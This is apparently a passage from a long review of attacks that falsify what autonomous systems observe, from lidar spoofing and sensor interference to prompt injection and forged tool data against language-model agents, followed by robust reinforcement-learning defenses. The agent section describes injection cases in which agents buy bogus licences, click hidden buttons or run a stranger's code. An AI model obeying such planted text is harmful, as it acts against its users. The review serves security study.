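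The first attacks on lidar replayed a sensor's own pulses and could only create points further from the car than the attacker's device, according to *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019). Later researchers placed points closer to the car than the device, which is more dangerous because a false object then appears between the car and the attacker. Cao and colleagues also attacked the software that interprets the scan. With full knowledge of the neural network that detects objects, they searched for a pattern of points that it would detect as an obstacle, and found that about 60 points were enough.

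Such results rest on the assumption that an attacker can reproduce a chosen pattern accurately on a real sensor. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, pointed out that nobody had shown this systematically, and that almost all earlier work had used a single model, the Velodyne VLP-16. They tested nine models. With better equipment, they could place more than 6,000 false points on the VLP-16, in the shape of a car or a person, but it was the only model on which an attacker could draw a chosen shape. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict when a false pulse should arrive.

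Hiding a real object turned out to be easier. The attacker does not need precise timing, only enough signal to overwhelm the genuine returns from one direction, and the attack worked on newer sensors too. This resembles jamming in some ways, but it still produces a false observation. A GPS receiver that loses its satellites can report that it has no position, whereas driving software may treat a direction without a coherent object as open road, even if a pedestrian is there.

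### From the laboratory to a moving car

Until recently, nobody had spoofed the lidar of a vehicle moving faster than 5 km/h, or from more than about 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports tests at up to 60 km/h and 110 metres. On a private road, a person drove towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane while roadside equipment tracked the car's lidar and tried to hide the pedestrian from it. The researchers tested two newer sensors, including the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, a coded pattern that lets a sensor recognise its own light.

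The table gives the share of measurements at 60 km/h in which the software missed the pedestrian. The no-attack figures come from separate runs.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
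| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

The attack clearly worked on the Livox sensor. The pedestrian stayed hidden until the car was about 20 metres away, which is the distance it needs to stop from 60 km/h even if it reacts instantly. On the AT128, the attack was effective beyond 40 metres. But between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about as often without any attack, so the 50% success rate at that range is not evidence that the attack worked. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attribute the drop at closer range to their equipment failing to pick up the sensor's light in some scans.

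They also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system. At 5 km/h it normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car. In another test, at 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a nonexistent wall and stayed there until the attack ended. These are the first end-to-end results on a real self-driving vehicle, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The speeds were low, the vehicle carried an older sensor with a predictable scan, and its object detection used lidar alone. The researchers did not attack a self-driving car at 60 km/h, though they think the same consequences are very likely at that speed.

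Vehicles also use lidar to work out their own position, by matching each scan against a map or an earlier scan. False points can skew this match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. The attack was harder in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets, where the genuine points outweigh the false ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues raised the success rate in such places by changing the false points over time. They also found that checking the lidar result against the vehicle's inertial sensors exposes the attack and limits the drift in the estimated position.

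*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how an attacker can use ordinary mirrors instead of a laser to redirect a lidar's own pulses, so that an object appears where there is none or a real one disappears. In tests with Autoware, the mirrors led to hazardous driving. Although a mirror is a real object, the attack still falsifies the observation, because it gives the car false information about whether the lane is clear. Randomized timing and fingerprinting are unlikely to stop it, since the returning light is the sensor's own.

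### Disturbing the sensor itself

Phones, drones and cars use tiny accelerometers and gyroscopes to measure their own motion. A common type of accelerometer contains a mass on a spring. Acceleration displaces the mass, and the chip converts the displacement into a number. Sound waves also push on the mass, and at the structure's resonant frequency they can displace it enough to look like real motion. In earlier work, researchers crashed a drone by aiming such sound at its gyroscope, but this only made the sensor malfunction. *WALNUT*, by Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), investigated whether sound could make an accelerometer output values chosen by the attacker.

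Sound can make an accelerometer report false motion, at least on small devices. According to Electronics360's *MEMS Accelerometers May Be Vulnerable To Sound Wave Attacks* (2017), a stationary Samsung phone's accelerometer produced a signal that spelled "WALNUT", and a Fitbit counted steps that nobody had taken. Tom's Hardware's *'Walnut' Attack Uses Sound To Trick Sensors* describes how researchers could use sound to disrupt the steering of a toy car controlled by a phone's accelerometer.

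A small false acceleration can become a large position error, because an estimator adds up acceleration to get speed, and speed to get position. Uncorrected, a constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the estimated position 5 metres off after 10 seconds and 180 metres off after a minute, but vehicles have other sensors to correct it. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that the sound source has to be close to the target and precisely aligned with it, and that background noise, shielding and the sensor's mounting all reduce the effect. A drone in flight is therefore a much harder target than a phone on a table. Some flight controllers also carry several inertial sensors that resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone does not affect them all.

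Electromagnetic interference can also produce false sensor readings by acting on the electronics. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) shows that it can reach a lidar's circuits for receiving light, steering the beam and monitoring the device, even in products that have passed strict interference tests. Because the false values arise inside the device, a defense that examines only the incoming light would not catch them.

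### False readings on the link

The best-known industrial case is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It infected controllers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and made the centrifuges run in ways that damaged them. Meanwhile, it replayed readings recorded during normal operation, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

Stuxnet was only partly an observation attack, because it also changed the control program and, through it, the true state of the machines. The false readings kept people from stepping in. Recorded readings served this purpose better than invented ones because they had the right noise and the right relations to each other, so they would pass a check on plausibility alone. The attackers did not have to fake a pressure or a speed in the physical world, because they controlled the path between the sensors and the people who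 relied on them.

Pilots and air traffic controllers exchange some instructions as text messages, and GAO warns that weak authentication would let an attacker send a false message cancelling a flight's clearance. Ships broadcast their positions to one another to avoid collisions. Bhatti and Humphreys note that a ship with a spoofed GPS receiver may also broadcast its false position. Nearby ships then receive a false observation even though nobody attacked their sensors.

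### What limits the attacks

Aiming the laser is a serious problem for an attacker. At 100 metres, an error of one degree moves the beam by 1.7 metres, far enough to miss a roof-mounted sensor. The system that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built could track a car only from side to side, so it needed a flat, straight road and a lidar at a known height. An attacker who wants to add an object must also time each pulse to within about 7 nanoseconds to place a false point within a metre of the intended distance. A laser also needs a clear line of sight, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that fog, heavy rain and snow weaken both the lidar and attacks on it. A false object usually has to be close to make a car brake hard, but a nearby object returns many closely spaced points, which are hard to imitate. On modern sensors, it is difficult to fake anything within 5 metres.

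Most attacks must also keep working over multiple scans, because driving software tracks objects from scan to scan and smooths out brief errors. If an attack succeeds in 90% of scans and each scan is independent, it succeeds in ten scans in a row only 35% of the time. One study in the survey tested attacks that make a car mispredict another vehicle's path, and found it much harder to sustain the error over six frames than to cause it in one. Creating a false obstacle can do damage more quickly than hiding a real one, since a few scans may be enough to trigger the brakes.

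The rest of the vehicle's software can also stop an error. In the survey by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combines several sensors. The other 55 may also work against such systems, but that cannot be assumed. One published attack disturbs the detected outline of a parked car so that the victim's software predicts a sudden movement and brakes. It would not work against Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, because Apollo does not predict the paths of stationary objects. Combining sensors does not always prevent an attack, however. Other researchers drove a simulated car off the road by spoofing GPS when its other position sources were weak.

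### A different kind of budget

Few of these attacks stay within the small distance from the true state that reinforcement-learning theory usually allows. The yacht's displayed position was eventually 700 metres from its real one. A lidar attack leaves most of the scan unchanged but can move the affected points by tens of metres. An l-infinity bound large enough to allow this would also let the attacker move every other point by up to the same distance, which no roadside laser has done.

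Limiting how many points the attacker can change, and in which direction, is closer to how real spoofing works. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar perception, sets such limits based on what spoofing devices have achieved. Its easy attacks add 100 to 200 points, its medium ones 300 to 500 and its hard ones 500 to 1,000. For attacks that hide objects, it varies the width of the sector under attack. This is similar to an l0 budget, except that the corrupted points must be next to each other.

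In satellite navigation, the attacker is limited mainly by how fast the error can grow. Let d be the gap between the reported and the true position. The attacker of the yacht could change d by half a metre each second without detection, but d itself had no fixed limit. At that rate it reaches 30 metres after a minute and 1.8 km after an hour. The theory's fixed set B(s) does not capture this drift, but we can add d to the state and let the attacker choose any reading close to s + d. Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is then still an ordinary Markov decision process, with a larger state space. The attack is hard to defend against because the defender cannot see d and each new reading is consistent with the one before.

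In other respects, real attackers are less powerful than the theory's all-knowing adversary. The Texas group had to track the drone's position to control it, and the roadside laser missed some scans. Having to change a false reading slowly also rules out some of the theory's most damaging strategies. In the three-state example, the adversary could switch from one lie to a very different one between steps. A spoofer who has slowly moved a ship's apparent position 200 metres to the left cannot show it 200 metres to the right a moment later without causing a jump that a simple check would catch.

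## False data and planted commands in what language-model agents read

A language model receives both its observations and its instructions as text, so a false observation can misinform the agent or give it a new task. A spoofed GPS signal can make a ship's receiver report the wrong position, but it cannot give the autopilot a new destination, because the autopilot treats the reported position only as data.

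### How an observation reaches the model

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the model's input, or context. It begins with a system prompt, in which the developer describes the available tools and sets rules. The user's request comes next, followed by the result of each tool call as the agent works.

Tool results usually have a structure, such as a mail tool returning each email as a record with fields for the sender, subject and body. The mail service fills in the sender, while whoever wrote the email controls the subject and body. Punctuation and labels mark where each field begins and ends, and ordinary software follows these marks exactly. A language model receives the record as a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and has to infer the structure from them.

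Developers label the parts of the context to separate data from instructions, and train models to give the labelled instructions priority. But the labels are themselves tokens, and training only makes the model likely to follow them. Developers also cannot tell the model to ignore every instruction it finds in data, because a user may ask an agent to follow an installation guide, and the agent should then carry out the guide's instructions.

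Software usually converts a web page before the model sees it. The browser agents that Choi and colleagues examined strip out the markup and invisible content and list the remaining buttons, links and passages of text, each with an identifier. The software keeps a table that links each identifier to the real element on the page, so when the model asks to click element 7, the software can find it and click it. Other agents work from screenshots. *Mobile Probe*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), deals with agents that read a phone's screen and operate its apps. Invisible text is of little use against these agents, so an attacker has to rely on what an app visibly displays, such as a message or a fake dialog box.

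Some agents also keep notes between sessions and load them into later contexts. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, warns that a document from a routine web search can corrupt these notes and affect an unrelated task weeks later. The attacker then doesn't need to tamper with anything the agent observes afterward. In one attack that Chu cites, outsiders who could only send the agent queries planted false records in its memory 98.2% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure whether the records later caused harm. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of 116 papers tests attacks that span several sessions, so there is little evidence on how often planted records do harm.

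### Commands hidden in data

Jin and colleagues trace the systematic study of planted commands to *Not what you've signed up for*, a 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues. The paper showed that instructions in outside content can take over an agent even if the attacker has no access to what the user types.

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024 to measure the risk from planted commands. The benchmark gives an agent ordinary tasks involving simulated email, cloud storage, Slack messages, banking and travel planning, and hides commands in the data that the agent's tools return. Choi and colleagues used it to measure how many tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks, and how often it does what an attacker wants. They judged each attack by checking which tools the agent had called, what had changed in the simulated accounts and what the agent had told the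 user.

Researchers tried 935 planted commands on an agent built on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, with no added defenses. About two of the commands succeeded (0.2%). Developers now train models to ignore such commands, and on this test the training seems to have worked. However, the researchers used the benchmark's existing attacks without adapting them to the model, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agent would resist an attacker who did adapt them.

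Newer tests give much higher rates. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, a language-model judge classed an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, compared with 15.4% for a simpler automatic check. Newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak model can score well because it fails to carry out the attacker's task.

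*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026) tested more recent models, using coding agents from OpenAI's GPT-6 family that could control physical equipment. Commands planted in emails, vendor updates and device driver output succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. No agent refused a task or asked for confirmation. The number of cases was probably small, since the exact percentages match 9 and 10 successes out of 11.

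GPT-6 and GPT-5.2 were tested on different tasks, with different tools and attacks, so the results don't show that GPT-6 is hundreds of times more vulnerable. But a near-zero score on one benchmark evidently does not mean the score will be as low on other kinds of work.

Jin and colleagues point out another reason why low attack success rates can mislead. Most tests of phone agents plant the command at a fixed point, so an agent that takes a different route through the task never sees it and is counted as safe. If an agent obeys half of the commands it reads but reaches the relevant page in only 20% of runs, its measured attack success rate is 10%. Jin and colleagues instead observe the agent's route before choosing where to plant the command. On 83 attack scenarios in 12 phone apps, this method succeeded more often than handwritten attacks and earlier automated ones.

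The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another solution, from the security company Gray Swan. The company collected 85 real runs of coding and personal agents, and it restarts each run at the point where the agent reads the planted command, so every model under test sees the attack. But a model may behave oddly when continuing another model's run, and Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude models. The report therefore advises caution when comparing rates between models.

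### Planted commands on the live web

Benchmarks do not show how often an agent will meet a planted command in ordinary use. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for phrases typical of such commands and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted commands on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. The Internet Archive had copies of some of these pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained a planted command.

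Most of these commands had purposes other than robbing an agent's user. The sites' own operators had placed 81% of them, and 2% were in comments and other contributions from visitors. The researchers found more commands through two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. The table shows the commands' purposes, and some had more than one.

| Purpose | Commands |
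|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

About 87% of the commands were invisible to human visitors. To test the commands, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the planted command in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when the researchers had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden. It was 1.1% when the models were given the page's HTML. A fifth of the HTML runs failed, mainly because the code was too long for some models, and this accounts for part of the difference. In six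 runs, a model identified the command as an attack but still followed it.

These figures are for summaries, not for agents that can spend money or delete files. The count of commands is a minimum, because a search for known English phrases misses commands that are worded unusually or written in other languages, as well as most pages that require a login.

Google searched the same public archive, Common Crawl, and published its findings in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Few were sophisticated. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of cases, so the increase may have started from a very low base.

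Some people are already trying to make money this way. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes malicious websites that impersonate legitimate services to manipulate agents. In a July article with the same title, Mascellino (2026) details two campaigns. One site posed as the documentation of a software library and instructed coding agents to buy a bogus licence key for $3 in cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included hidden text telling agents to treat it as the real site.

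Zscaler, a security company, ran its own agent on the first site with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. On the second site, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the imitation as genuine, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real DeBank. No model was fooled when it could compare the imitation with the real site. The models' mistake was partly to believe something false, and an agent can do that without reading any command.

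### False facts in search results

Researchers can search for the typical wording of planted commands, but invented reviews and false prices look like real ones, so surveys of this kind cannot count them.

Research on false data grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's context before the model answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues attacked such systems by adding malicious passages to the collection. A false passage can work without containing an instruction, but the search has to retrieve it and the model has to base its answer on it rather than on the genuine passages.

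Zhan and colleagues adapted this method in POTEMKIN, a test program that intercepts and alters the results of an agent's tools before the agent sees them. They tested five agents in about 11,000 runs. In the first of two attacks, each agent checked factual claims against ten retrieved passages, some of them false. Excluding runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict, the agents were wrong 7.9% of the time without an attack. With one false passage in ten, the error rate was about five times as high, at 40.2%. It rose to 55.8% with three false passages and 57.9% with five.

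False passages misled the agents most often when written in the neutral style of a news agency, leading to wrong verdicts 55% of the time, compared with 42% for a formal, academic style and 37% for rumours. Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious (14.5% against 6.8%). This second result is weaker than it sounds, because the percentages appear to represent only about ten errors against five.

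The second attack could waste an agent's tool calls even if the agent believed nothing false about its question. The agents followed references through a collection of 9,878 genuine scientific papers, to which the researchers had added fake papers that cited one another in a circle. An agent that entered the circle could use up much of its limit of ten tool calls there. After entering, all but one of the agents wasted, on average, between 45% and 73% of their steps.

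The table gives results for the original five agents and for five newer ones that Zhan and colleagues later tested on 100 scenarios per attack.

| Agent | Wrong verdicts, five of ten passages false | Runs that entered a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
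| *Newer:* Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| *Newer:* GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| *Newer:* Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| *Newer:* Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| *Newer:* DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The table does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. In both groups, the agents that best resisted false passages also tended to enter fewer traps, although five agents are too few to establish a pattern. A more detailed analysis in the paper supports the weaker claim that the two weaknesses are largely separate. Zhan and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which runs would fail under one attack, and it did little better than chance at predicting failures under the other. An agent that scores well against false passages may therefore still be vulnerable to traps.

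Llama-3 had a low trap rate because it used the tools enough to be at real risk in only 8 of its 450 runs, not because it was cautious. It entered a trap in 7 of those 8. Something similar may explain why Claude's rate rose from 25% to 58% between versions. The older Claude often did not follow references, but when it did, it entered a trap 51% of the time. An agent that checks more sources gives an attacker more chances to mislead it. The newer agents got out of traps sooner, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wasting less than 20% of their steps in them.

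These tests assume a powerful attacker who can alter what a tool returns. Zhan and colleagues consider this most realistic where agents discover third-party tools or search collections that accept user contributions. It is harder with web search, where the attacker has to get false pages ranked highly, and harder still in closed systems. Even the newer models in the table date from early 2026 or before, and developers have since replaced most of them.

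### Forged buttons and forged authors

Choi and colleagues studied a different kind of false data, in which the attacker forges the information an agent uses to tell what it is looking at and whom to believe, such as a button's identifier, a comment's author or the record of which tools have run. The agent's tools normally generate this information, so the agent has good reason to trust it. But the agent's context also contains text written by strangers, and if that text resembles a tool's format, the model may mistake part of it for the tool's own output.

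Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarize a product's reviews. One review contains a forged entry that leads the model to associate the "buy" button's identifier with a harmless "read more" button. When the model tries to click "read more", it outputs that identifier, which the software looks up in its table before clicking "buy". The attack changes only the model's understanding of the page, leaving the user's request, the real buttons and the software's table intact. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which uses random identifiers.

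Two other forgeries worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one, a developer asks the agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer. A stranger's comment makes it look as if the maintainer had recommended the stranger's own code, and the agent runs it. In the other, a developer asks the agent to review a proposed change to a program and accept it if it is safe. The description of the change contains a false record of the agent having already looked at harmless code, and the agent accepts the real change without reading it.

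The stranger's comment contains a command as well as false data. But the user had told the agent to follow the maintainer's advice, and the agent was still doing that task while deceived about who had written the comment.

Asking the user for approval did not prevent these attacks. Claude in Chrome asked before it clicked but did not show which element it was about to click. The coding agents explained why they wanted to run a command, but they based their explanations on the forged data, so the explanations looked sensible. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have acknowledged the problems that Choi and colleagues reported to them.

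The researchers also measured how often six models accepted forged data when run outside a full agent. For records in JSON, a common data format, the rate was 31% to 43%. For lists of web-page elements, it ranged from 33% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The web figures are rough because they seem to be based on only 15 cases per model.

In AgentDojo, 108 attacks with forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time against the same GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted almost all of the 935 planted commands. The comparison somewhat favours the forgeries because they were new, while developers had time to train models against the older commands. Still, the gap is very large, plausibly because learning to ignore instructions in data does not teach a model to doubt data that contains no instructions. All six models have since been superseded, and the rates for current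 ones may be different.

### Signs that may be guidance or an attack

A road sign is an instruction in an agent's surroundings that the agent should usually obey. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes three identical signs that tell a driver to turn right. One leads around a roadblock, one merely points to a car park, and an attacker has put up the third to send the car off a cliff. An agent that avoids the cliff by ignoring every sign will hit the roadblock.

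A sign planted to mislead an agent combines sensor spoofing with a planted command. Like the mirrors that mislead a lidar, the sign is a real object that the attacker places where a sensor will pick it up, and the sensor works correctly. But the sign also carries words, which the model may treat as an order. The model cannot tell from the words alone who put the sign up or whether that person had any authority to do so.

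Chang and colleagues tested seven models that accept both images and text, using them as agents that edit pictures or handle household objects. They added a line of text to each image. Some lines were helpful, such as a notice that a picture was under copyright or that a microwave was out of order. Others were misleading and were meant to change the task or make the agent do something harmful. An agent counted as following the text if its plan was closer to the text's goal than to the user's. The table shows how often four of the agents followed the text when no defense was used.

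| Model | Followed helpful text | Followed misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5 | 3.7% | 0.0% |

In a separate test, most of the seven models could find and read more than 80% of such text, so poor reading does not explain the low figures. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading lines but also almost none of the helpful ones. It would look like the safest of the four on attack success alone, but a robot that ignores warning notices is not safe. The basic tests placed the text in white letters in a corner of the image, not on a sign in the scene, so the results show how much weight a model gives to words in a picture but not how well it can tell a genuine sign from a planted one.

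The researchers also tried making small changes to every pixel, an attack common in reinforcement-learning research. They limited each change to 16 of 255 brightness levels (an l-infinity budget). With full access to Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, they made the agent adopt a misleading plan in 94% of cases, compared with 3% for random noise. The altered images almost never worked on GPT-4o, whose internals they could not access. Readable text transfers more easily between models because any model that can read may act on it. By rewording the misleading text in the picture-editing task, Chang and colleagues raised the rate at which GPT-4o followed it from 8% to 29%.

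Newer models have also replaced the ones in that study. The GPT-6 agents in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* are much more recent, and they carried out planted commands, some of which contradicted the scene in front of them. Those commands arrived in emails and software messages, so the result does not show how the same agents would treat a misleading sign. But it does mean that an agent can have an accurate view of its surroundings and still follow a written command that contradicts it.

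## Training agents to withstand corrupted observations

A designer who cannot keep false observations away from an agent can still train it to act well when it receives them. The method is much the same for every kind of agent. During training, the agent receives both true and falsified versions of its observations, and the training algorithm penalises it for acting differently on the falsified ones. For example, a robot learns to apply nearly the same force when a position reading is slightly off, and a language model learns to write the same summary of a page whether or not the page contains a hidden command.

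This makes sense only if the same action is right in both cases, which is usually true when an attack adds faint noise to a game screen but often untrue when it shows the agent a false price.

### Penalising a change of action

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues based a training method on their bound on lost value. The bound decreases as D decreases, where D is the largest change in the agent's action probabilities that a permitted falsification can cause. They therefore added a penalty for such changes to the agent's usual training objective.

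Consider a robot with a Gaussian policy. For each state s, a neural network computes a mean force μ(s), and the robot draws its actual force from a normal distribution with that mean and a standard deviation σ. If an adversary replaces s with ŝ, the mean moves to μ(ŝ) and σ stays the same. The total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of difference, which puts a ceiling of √(KL/2) on it. For two normal distributions with the same σ,

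KL = (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / 2σ²

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the worst permitted reading moves the mean force from 0.2 to 0.4. The divergence is 0.04/0.5 = 0.08, so the total variation distance is at most √0.04 = 0.2. (Its exact value is about 0.16.) The full penalty adds up the worst cases over the states that the robot has recently visited:

κ × Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / 2σ²

The weight κ sets how much steadiness counts relative to reward. If a robot has several joints, there is one such squared term for each joint.

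Before the algorithm can reduce the penalty, it has to find the worst ŝ for each state. It can't do this by starting at s and following the slope uphill, because the penalty has its minimum at s and the slope there is zero. One solution adds random noise to every step of the search. Another, convex relaxation, computes an upper bound on how far the network's output can move for any permitted reading, and training then lowers that bound.

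In Q-learning, the agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action and takes the action with the highest value. The total variation distance is then either 0 or 1, which gives the algorithm no slope to follow. Zhang and colleagues penalise a shrinking margin instead. If a* is the best action in the true state, the penalty for that state is

max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

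where c is a small positive number. Suppose that the best move in Pong is "up", and that on the worst permitted screen "up" has a value of 5.0 and "down" 4.7. The difference is −0.3. With c = 0.5, training keeps pushing the two values apart until "up" leads by 0.5, and beyond that the penalty stays constant.

The bound depends on the worst of all possible states, but the penalty covers only the states the agent visited in training. The agent may therefore be less steady if an attacker drives it into unfamiliar states.

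### The 2020 results

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In the Hopper task, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for hopping forward. The attacker knew the policy and could shift each normalised reading by up to 0.075. An ordinary PPO agent scored 3,168 on average without an attack and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. Random noise within the same limit lowered the score about a tenth as much, to 2,915.

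Earlier researchers had attacked the agent while it learned, as is common with image classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues did this in half of the training steps, the agent scored 174 even without an attack. With the penalty, it scored 3,523 without an attack and 1,403 under the strongest one, which was almost double the ordinary agent's score but 60% below its own score without an attack. The penalty worked much better on Humanoid, a harder walking task, where the agent's score dropped only from 6,624 to 6,074 under attack, while ordinary PPO's dropped from 5,271 to 884.

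In Pong, scores run from −21 to 21, and the attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of the brightness range. The attack lowered an ordinary Q-learning agent's score from 21 to −21, while the agent with the penalty still scored 21.

### Training against a learned attacker

A year later, Zhang and colleagues attacked such agents with the adversary they had trained by reinforcement learning. Under this attack, the reward of a Hopper agent trained with the penalty fell from 3,705 to 1,076. The penalty steadies the neural network's output but does not remove a weakness in the policy itself, like that of the grid agent that ran into a trap.

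Their answer was alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA. The agent and the adversary are two neural networks that take turns:

1. The adversary stays fixed while the agent plays a batch of episodes on falsified observations and updates its policy to earn more.
2. The agent stays fixed while the adversary plays another batch, receives the negative of the agent's reward, and updates its rule for falsifying observations.
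3. Both steps repeat until training ends.

The agent has to learn from the false observations it sees, since giving it the true states during training led to worse results. Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents a memory of earlier observations, because against a fixed adversary the agent faces a partially observed problem.

The table shows average scores without an attack and under the most damaging of six types of attack. Each method's scores come from the agent with median robustness among the 21 trained with that method.

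| Agent | Hopper: clean / attacked | Ant: clean / attacked | HalfCheetah: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO with penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

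The combination did best under attack in every task. According to the paper's text, ATLA alone beat the penalty on Hopper, but the table shows 976 for ATLA and 1,076 for the penalty. Without memory, ATLA gave almost no protection on Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 readings for an attacker to alter. The penalty halved the score without an attack on HalfCheetah. The same paper also reports a better result for the older method of attacking an agent while it learns. The Hopper agent trained this way scored 2,755 without an attack, so the collapse to 174 was not inevitable, but it scored only 291 under attack.

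ATLA needs many simulated episodes because it trains an adversary as well as the agent. If the two take turns training for one batch each, half of all the episodes go to the adversary. Learning to falsify a game screen is harder still, because the adversary has to choose a change for every pixel. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a variant called PA-ATLA that avoids this problem. Its adversary chooses only a target action, and a gradient calculation then finds a change to the screen that pushes the agent towards that action.

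### Cheaper methods and newer ones

Liang, Sun and colleagues removed the adversary's episodes altogether in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), which introduced WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning. The agent learns a second value function alongside the usual one:

Q_w(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ min over a′ in A′ of Q_w(s′, a′) ]

Here A′ is the set of actions that some permitted falsification of s′ could make the agent take. If the attacker can trick a car into either braking (worth 4) or changing lanes (worth −50), the car values the next state at −50 even if it would normally brake. The agent can estimate A′ from bounds on its own network, so it needs no attacked episodes. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), the agent then acts on a mixture of the two value functions. That paper's own method,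 "virtual" alternating training, is another attempt to get the benefit of a learned opponent with fewer resources.

The 2026 work mostly recombines these parts. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) trains several agents with a shared policy to reach their goals, attacks their inputs during training, and applies the 2020 penalty. It adds a second penalty for reacting to small random changes, which takes less computation because it needs no search for the worst case. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark from October, includes the combination of ATLA, memory and penalty from the table above, and still uses the 2021 budgets of 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah. Fixed budgets make results easier to compare across years, but nobody derived these values from what a spoofer can do to a real sensor.

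### Beyond the training budget

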